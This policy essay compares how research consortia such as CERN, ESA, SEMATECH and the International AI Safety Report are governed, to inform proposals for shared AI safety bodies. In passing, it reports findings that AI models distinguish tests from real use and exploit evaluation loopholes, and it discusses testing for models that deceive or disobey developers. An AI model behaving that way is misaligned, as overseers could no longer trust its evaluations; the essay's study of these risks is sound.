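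Each funder nominates proteins for the consortium to study. The consortium combines the nominations into one list, and its scientists decide which proteins to attempt and in what order. The list is confidential because a company's choices could reveal which drugs it hopes to develop. *Open data partnerships between firms and universities* (2015), a study of the consortium by Markus Perkmann and Henri Schildt, calls this "mediated revealing", in which a company tells a trusted intermediary what it wants to learn without telling its competitors.

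Secrecy ends once the scientists have solved a structure and put it in a public database for anyone to use. Neither the consortium nor its funders patent the structures, so the funders have no property to divide, which removes a common source of conflict in joint research. Each company can still patent drugs it develops from the published structures.

A company may be willing to help pay for results that its rivals get free, because other funders share the cost. Suppose four funders contribute £5 million each, and the consortium solves 200 protein structures. The full cost is £100,000 per structure, but a funder that can use all 200 pays only £25,000 for each. A company that needs just 40 pays £125,000 for each, and would do better to work alone if it could solve them for £100,000 each. A funder with the right to nominate proteins is more likely to get enough useful structures to stay.

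The consortium also promises to solve a set number of structures in each funding period, several hundred in the first. Funders can count the results in the public database, so they have less need to supervise the scientists or argue about whether the work is on track. But scientists who have to reach a total will be tempted to choose easy proteins. The consortium reduced this problem by letting funders mark some of their nominations as priorities.

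It has since published well over 1,000 structures, but its subject made cooperation easier. A protein's structure is rarely controversial, while a study of diesel fumes can cost its sponsors a great deal of money. Letting funders nominate proteins therefore poses less risk to the research than letting them choose studies of their own products. Because the list is confidential, the public still cannot check whether companies' requests crowd out proteins linked to neglected diseases. Charities and public agencies can protect research on those proteins only by making their own nominations.

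Some AI safety work resembles the consortium's. Developers could privately nominate types of attack that worry them, and a shared laboratory could publish defences without revealing whose model was vulnerable. A test that ranks named models is closer to air pollution research, because the results will harm some sponsors. Output goals would also be harder to set, since 100 trivial tests may be worth less than one that detects whether a model is deceiving its developers.

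### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and how to manage them. Governments asked for it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

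Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair makes the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Each participating government nominates one person to an advisory panel, which meets at least twice and comments on drafts. The chair looks for consensus but decides alone if the panel cannot agree. Members who object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The writers, like the Health Effects Institute, make no policy recommendations.

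A government that objects to a paragraph in the AI report can publish its reasons beside it, and readers can judge both. In the IPCC's climate summaries, by contrast, one country's refusal can delete a paragraph.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second full edition in February 2026. Its more than 30 writers, led by Bengio, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the European Union, nominated advisers. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also reviewed a draft.

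The final text contains findings that AI companies and governments might have preferred to soften. The writers warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They also note that most efforts to manage risk are still voluntary. These passages suggest that reviewers did not remove everything unwelcome, but only the drafts and comments could show whether they weakened anything else.

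The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version, and it is not among the countries that nominated advisers. Its reasons are unclear. A rule of unanimous approval would have forced the writers to satisfy the American government or give up the text. Instead, they published it without American support two weeks before an AI summit in Delhi.

However, this independence also makes the findings easier for governments to ignore. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A minister who has approved an IPCC summary line by line will find it awkward to dispute the findings later, but one who only nominated an adviser to the AI report can ignore it without embarrassment. The absence of the United States matters particularly because most leading developers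 are based there. Advisers are supposed to make up for some of this by promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the report's member list.

One proposal for a different body would have given governments more of a stake without letting any one of them block the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested an advisory council that could amend a scientific report on AI if two-thirds of its members agreed, and would approve the final version by consensus if possible and by two-thirds if not. On a council of 30, a government would need 19 others to delete a sentence. But 11 members could together block approval of the whole report, so writers might still soften a passage that a large group disliked.

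Britain chose the chair, and its AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat. The 2024 rules allow the secretariat to advise on who should write the report. Britain agreed to keep providing this support until the participating countries find a permanent international home, according to the UK government (2025). The chair can reject the secretariat's advice, but would have trouble producing another edition if Britain withdrew its staff and no other government replaced them.

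### What a firewall cannot fix

Sponsors can stop paying a body even if it protects its research decisions well. The National Academies, a US non-profit that advises the government on science, released an advance copy of a 2025 report on how pollution and other pressures combine to affect health. That autumn the EPA cancelled its contract for the report without a public explanation, according to campaigners quoted in an NYU Law press release (2026). The findings were already public, but the report stayed a "pre-publication" copy and the planned consultation with affected communities did not take place.

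Some research on the subject continued after the EPA's decision. In September 2025 the Health Effects Institute published its own guide to assessing combined exposures, through an energy programme funded by the EPA, the oil and gas industry and private foundations. A second body with other sponsors can continue research on a subject when one contract ends. Reserves also help, since staff can finish work in progress while they look for new money.

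Control over data and models is a harder problem for AI safety than for air pollution research. Anyone can put a pollution monitor beside a road, and researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions by testing cars on ordinary roads, without needing the company's permission. Outsiders do need the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model, so even a fully independent review committee would have nothing to review if the developer refused.

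The *International AI Safety Report* does not ask for access because its writers review existing research, so they depend on what others choose to publish. If a company tests a model for dangerous abilities and keeps the results private, the writers can note that the results are missing but cannot supply them. The institute's reanalysis succeeded partly because the original researchers handed over their data. A similar check on an AI company's safety tests would need an access agreement that the company could not cancel if the results were unfavorable.

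A firewall also cannot correct a scope that was too narrow from the start. The Health Effects Institute's charter covers the health effects of vehicle emissions and other pollutants, so it excludes deaths in road accidents. Similarly, a laboratory whose charter covers only criminal misuse of AI could study misuse rigorously and independently but never examine a model that disobeys its developer. Better reviewers also could not have added the subjects missing from the Innovative Medicines Initiative's agenda.

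A chair or board can also narrow the scope later for good reasons. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 report to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most advanced AI, and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They did so after consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel on AI. The scope of that panel's first report includes environmental effects and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs the panel, which makes it easier to divide the work but gives him influence over the scope of both.

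Founders who want a broad scope have to secure it before the firewall exists, when sponsors have the most power because they have not yet paid and can still refuse to join.

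## Voting rules, optional programmes and narrow missions

A firewall protects research once the sponsors have agreed what to pay for. They still have to set budgets and start new programmes, and if decisions must be unanimous, one refusal can block either. Three bodies outside AI found ways to act without everyone's consent. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, members can outvote a reluctant government and still make it pay towards what they approved. The European Space Agency (ESA) lets governments stay out of programmes they dislike. SEMATECH, a consortium of US chip makers, began with one narrow task and five years of promised public money.

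### CERN: one vote each, payment by income

CERN provides particle accelerators that most universities and many countries could not afford alone. Chatham House notes that CERN has concentrated on basic science rather than technical standards or benchmarks.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote in the governing Council, regardless of how much it pays. Members pay in proportion to their national income, and the Council resets the shares every three years. It can cap the largest shares and charge poorer members less. If the Council raised the budget by 100 million Swiss francs, a country that pays a fifth of the budget would still owe 20 million francs of the increase even if it had voted against it.

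The required majority depends on the decision. The last column assumes 24 members, about the present number, of whom 18 vote:

| Decision | Majority needed | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Routine matters | More than half of those voting | 10 |
| Yearly budget | Two-thirds of those voting | 12 |
| New programme, choice of director-general, scale of payments | Two-thirds of all members | 16 |
| Change to a programme's agreed spending limit | Two-thirds of all members, with no participant against | 16 |
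| New member state | All members | 24, so the vote must wait |
| Change to the treaty | Written acceptance by all members | 24 |

When a decision requires the support of two-thirds of all members and concerns a particular programme, two-thirds of the countries in that programme must also agree. The rules roughly balance the effort of reaching a decision against the harm to members who are outvoted. Members can settle the yearly budget fairly easily, but a new accelerator needs broader support because it may commit them for decades.

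A government that loses a vote cannot withdraw its funding immediately. If it gives notice to leave, its membership ends at the close of the following financial year, so it keeps paying for one to two years. If it stays but stops paying, it loses its vote once it owes more than the last two years' contributions. These rules weaken the threat to leave but don't remove it, because a large contributor can still give notice and wait for an offer.

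CERN ran into the limits of majority voting in the 1960s, when it planned an accelerator of about 300 gigaelectronvolts, roughly ten times the energy of its main machine. The plan called for a second laboratory, and several governments competed to host it. In 1968 Britain announced that it would not take part. The other members had enough votes to go ahead, but they would have had to cover Britain's share of the cost, and they still could not agree on a site.

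John Adams, who led the project, then proposed building the machine beside the existing laboratory in Geneva, where the older accelerator could feed particles into it. This reduced the cost and ended the contest over the site. Britain rejoined the project, and the Council approved it in February 1971. Majority voting had kept the plan going, but the members settled the dispute by finding a version that Britain, which had been reluctant to pay, would support.

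Decisions that required unanimity took longer. In December 1967 the Council recommended treaty amendments that allowed for the second laboratory. Every member had to accept them in writing, and they came into force only in January 1971.

That requirement also protects CERN's mission. The treaty limits CERN to pure science, bars work for military requirements and requires it to make its results public. Staff may not take instructions from any government. A majority can choose which accelerator to build, but it cannot make CERN a weapons laboratory if any member objects.

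### ESA: paying only for what you want

ESA began in 1975 as a merger of two European space organisations, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding*. All its members must pay for its science programme in proportion to the size of their economies. They choose whether to join most of its other programmes and how much to contribute.

In November 2025, ministers agreed a record budget of €22.3 billion for three years, which ESA (2025) puts at 17% more than in 2022 after inflation. The programme figures come from Payload's *ESA Secures Record Funding Levels at 2025 Council of Ministers*:

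| Programme | How members pay | Budget | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Mandatory | €3.79 billion | 17% |
| Earth observation | Optional | €3.46 billion | 16% |
| Human and robotic exploration | Optional | €2.98 billion | 13% |
| Everything else | Mostly optional | About €12 billion | 54% |

Optional funding can meet its overall target and still leave one area far short. ESA asked for €22.25 billion and got slightly more, although heise online's *ESA receives record budget of 22 billion euros* notes that members normally grant less than the agency proposes. But exploration received about a fifth less than the €3.7 billion ESA projected, according to European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25*. Many other programmes received more than ESA had requested for them. The director could not simply move that surplus to exploration, because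 each government had in effect earmarked its contribution.

Optional programmes also make it easier to start work in new areas. At the same meeting, ESA's members backed satellite services for security and "non-aggressive" defence purposes, which the agency called a historic change. They left subscriptions open until the following year so that more governments could join. A neutral country such as Austria or Ireland can decline to pay for such work, so it has less reason to block it.

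In return for joining, governments expect work for their own industries. Under ESA's principle of geographical return, each country's companies should receive contracts roughly in proportion to what their government pays. Suppose companies in country A could build a whole satellite for €80 million, and those in country B would charge €120 million. If A's companies do 60% of the work and B's do 40%, each group earns €48 million, and each government pays €48 million. The satellite costs €96 million, €16 million more than if A's companies had built all of it. But A's government pays €48 million instead of the €80 million it would have paid alone, and B's government can tell its voters that all the money it paid went to companies in B.

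The drawback of spreading funds across the paying countries could be greater in AI safety research. If most of the people able to study deceptive behaviour in AI models work in two countries, a programme funded by 12 governments would have to spend much of its money on less experienced teams. Some of those teams would learn the subject, which is a benefit, but results would come later.

Any member can veto funding even for ESA's mandatory science, because the agency's founding treaty requires members to agree unanimously on the level of mandatory funding for each five-year period. In 2025 they agreed to raise science spending by 3.5% a year above inflation. If this lasts all five years, the yearly budget will end up about 19% higher in real terms.

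### SEMATECH: one task and matched money

Japan had overtaken the United States in chip production when fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, incorporated SEMATECH in August 1987. Its purpose was to improve American chip manufacturing. It had a budget of about $200 million a year, and the US Defense Department matched the companies' contributions up to $100 million.

SEMATECH's member companies ran its programme, and GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) reports that Congress deliberately limited the Defense Department's power to change it. The department's research agency, DARPA, attended board meetings but was not a member. DARPA still had some influence through its funding. Before releasing money in 1988, it made SEMATECH promise a detailed operating plan and at least 20% of the budget for research outside the consortium's own site.

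Each company paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2%, while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. GAO spoke to executives at ten chip makers that had not joined, and most said their companies were too small to afford the minimum. Some of those companies might have had little say even if they had joined, since larger members reputedly had more control over spending.

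Member companies also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, who worked at the site in Austin, Texas, for six months to two and a half years. Several executives thought these employees spread SEMATECH's methods better than reports did. There was no firewall between researchers and funders, since many of the researchers had jobs to return to at the companies paying for the work, but SEMATECH did not have to judge its sponsors' products.

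### Focus or retreat?

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget internally, mainly on building and using a factory where members would develop advanced production methods together. In 1989 an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH then prioritized strengthening those suppliers. It cut spending on production methods and dropped work on testing, assembling and packaging chips.

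By 1991, SEMATECH was spending 48% of its budget on outside research, mostly through contracts with suppliers, according to GAO. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) cites a press report that puts the suppliers' share higher, at $130 million out of $233 million, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. SEMATECH was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity.

Some members had joined SEMATECH for its original plan. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had moved from developing better ways of making advanced chips to giving cash grants to equipment companies. The rules required them to give two years' notice before leaving, and they had no veto over the change.

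The shift was justified. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH found in *A Report to Congress* that American chip makers had grown stronger in 1989 while their suppliers remained weak. If the suppliers had collapsed, the chip makers would have depended on Japanese equipment, however good their own methods were. GAO criticised SEMATECH for recognising the problem too late.

But the new work was also easier for rivals to share. All the members bought equipment, and a more reliable machine helped each of them without revealing how any company made its best chips. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994) found in *SEMATECH and collaborative research* that SEMATECH's original aims were hard to achieve and that it turned to generic technology and the equipment industry.

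On balance, the evidence suggests that the change was a choice to focus rather than a retreat. If members had settled for the lowest common denominator, the programme should have been one that none of them minded, but it was specific enough to drive three companies away. The change was also based on a finding about purchases that others could check. Even so, members may have accepted that finding more readily because it moved the work away from their trade secrets. Records showing that members refused to share process projects would strengthen the case for a retreat, while records of technical failures would strengthen the case for focus.

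SEMATECH's narrow task kept most of its research short-term. About 80% of its research money went to projects expected to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. The text of a US National Science Foundation award, reproduced by Grantome, argues that SEMATECH is therefore a poor example for rivals who want to do long-term research together. MCC, an older American consortium, was meant to do long-term research, but the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) describes a tension between that purpose and its members' wish for quicker returns.

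### Did it work?

SEMATECH aimed to show by the end of 1992 that it could make state-of-the-art chips with only American equipment, a goal that outsiders could check. In July 1992, GAO judged it on schedule. However, meeting the goal would only bring the United States level with Japan in equipment, which fell short of SEMATECH's original mission of regaining world leadership in manufacturing.

Irwin and Klenow tested how SEMATECH membership affected companies' research spending. Spending should rise if companies used SEMATECH to commit one another to research that each would otherwise leave to its rivals. It should fall if they used SEMATECH to share results and avoid duplication. For instance, if 14 companies each spend $10 million testing the same machine, one shared test can save them $130 million without any loss of knowledge.

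Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies in a sample of 71, using data from 1970 to 1993 and allowing for lasting differences between companies. Membership appeared to lower research spending by about 1.4% of sales, which in 1991 came to about $300 million, or 9% of the industry's total. They concluded that sharing was the better explanation, and that sharing alone did not justify a public subsidy, since companies already had every incentive to save money.

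Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found serious problems with this estimate. The published study had swapped two sets of results, and 12 of the 71 companies did not make or design chips. When Flamm and Wang reran one version of the calculation with the original data, the estimated fall of about one percentage point almost disappeared. They added 46 companies and five years of data, but the results still varied widely with the method. They thought SEMATECH had probably reduced members' spending somewhat, but said this could not show whether the subsidy was justified.

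The same doubt would apply to an AI safety body. If its member companies spent less on their own safety research, they might have stopped repeating one another's tests, or they might be using the shared body as an excuse to do less. To tell which, an outsider would have to look at the work they had dropped.

The American chip industry recovered after 1987, and some people gave SEMATECH part of the credit. Irwin and Klenow were cautious about this because the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and the market was moving from memory chips towards microprocessors. They also noted that profits began to recover in 1988, sooner than new joint research could easily explain. But Intel believed SEMATECH had saved it $200–300 million, in return for contributions of about $17 million a year.

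Better evidence of SEMATECH's value to its members came when federal funding ended in 1996. The companies kept paying, and contributed more than before. They also admitted foreign companies, which the founders had excluded, and by the early 2000s five of its 13 members were foreign. This shows that the work was worth its price to the companies, but not what the public gained from the federal funding.

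The government had started funding SEMATECH without deciding when to stop. GAO listed several possible tests for ending the funding, including one from SEMATECH officials. They suggested that it continue until one of the largest members left because it no longer benefited enough. That rule would have let a single large company end the public subsidy by leaving, which would have given it a strong bargaining position if it wanted to change the programme.

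### What AI bodies share with these three

AI safety bodies can set measurable goals for some of their work. For example, the government institutes could aim for any two members to score the same model within one percentage point of each other on a standard test, though their pilot showed that this would take effort. But there is no agreed measure of whether a model would deceive its developers when it mattered. A body that must meet a target will be drawn to work it can measure, as SEMATECH was drawn to projects with quick results.

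Shared AI safety bodies have less secure membership than CERN, ESA or SEMATECH. CERN's and ESA's members have signed treaties, and SEMATECH's members had to give two years' notice before leaving. Members of the AI institute network can skip any project, and the NIST consortium shrank by about a third in 2026. Long notice periods would make budgets more stable, but a company may hesitate to commit two years of funding to research on models it expects to replace within months.

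A shared facility gives members a reason to stay when they lose a vote. Physicists who leave CERN, for example, lose access to its accelerators. A large computing centre could give members a similar reason to stay, since advanced AI research also has high fixed costs that universities struggle to meet. But unlike CERN, the centre would own only part of what the research needs unless it trained advanced models itself.

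AI differs from these earlier cases most in how fast it develops. CERN could spend three years changing its treaty because an accelerator stays useful for decades. SEMATECH worked in a faster-moving field, and its first plan lasted about two years. GAO wanted such bodies to start with realistic milestones and revise them later, while SEMATECH's officials stressed the need for flexibility. An AI body needs even more flexibility, so its founders would do better to fix the mission and total budget for several years than the projects.

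### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

People use "CERN for AI" for different plans. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes several, including one that would develop AI for public purposes such as clean energy and another that would work only on understanding and controlling AI systems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) likewise proposes an "AI Safety Project" as one of four types of international body. In *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, Wright objected in 2023 that some proposals were vague about how they would work and whether they aimed at safety or more capable AI.

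*Building CERN for AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is one of the more detailed plans. It would leave final control with the member countries, initially those in the EU and the European Economic Area, plus partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A board of their representatives would protect the mission. Two independent expert boards would advise, one on whether the work still fits the mission and the other on scaling up and releasing AI systems.

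The plan would reserve at least 25% of computing and staff spending for foundational research on making AI reliable and understandable, because money might otherwise drift towards "quick wins and immediate applications". A fixed share is easy to check and would survive a change of director. But the plan counts work on reducing AI models' factual errors as foundational, and companies want that too. Unless someone independent decides what qualifies, members could meet the 25% target with the most commercial research on the list and still neglect the study of deceptive models.

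The plan also has two missions, to develop the science of trustworthy AI and to speed up useful applications, and it calls for gains in European competitiveness and security from the first day. A majority of governments could in good faith favour applications year after year without breaking the charter. CERN's members have much less room to shift its priorities in this way because its treaty confines it to particle physics and closely related research.

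Governments may also be less willing to accept losing a vote at an institution that develops advanced AI than at CERN. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a budget of €35 billion over three years for such an institution, more than one and a half times ESA's. A country that paid a fifth would owe €7 billion. When a country loses a vote at CERN, it gets a machine it did not want, but nobody gains a military advantage and everyone can read the results. An AI institution would have to keep some of its work secret, and its members would care a great deal about who could use that work.

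A joint project limited to safety research fits CERN's rules better, because its members could publish most of the results and few of them would lose much if a rival read a better test for deception. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a joint project could make safety and security easier to ensure if it absorbed much of the world's most advanced AI development, but companies and governments would have to give up far more.

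Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN", according to Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, but the EU has so far built something else. Science|Business' opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short, and lists CERN's concentration of people, money and equipment in one place among the reasons for its success. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the EU invited bids in July 2026 for seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres. Spreading the investment across seven sites gives more countries a share, much as geographical return does at ESA, but would not by itself create a common research programme.

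Some critics think that even a well-designed laboratory would solve the wrong problem. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, and calls for a treaty with firm limits, followed by an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A laboratory could not make companies act on its findings. But inspectors would need tests that give the same result no matter who runs them, and a shared laboratory could plausibly develop them.

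Majority voting cannot help persuade governments to join in the first place. CERN's treaty took effect only after seven states had ratified it, including Switzerland as the host, and those states had to supply at least 75% of the contributions. Countries responsible for more than a quarter of the money could therefore have prevented CERN from starting. The founders of a CERN for AI would face the same problem and need much more money, and the governments they need most could demand a broader mission, a veto or a site of their own before signing.
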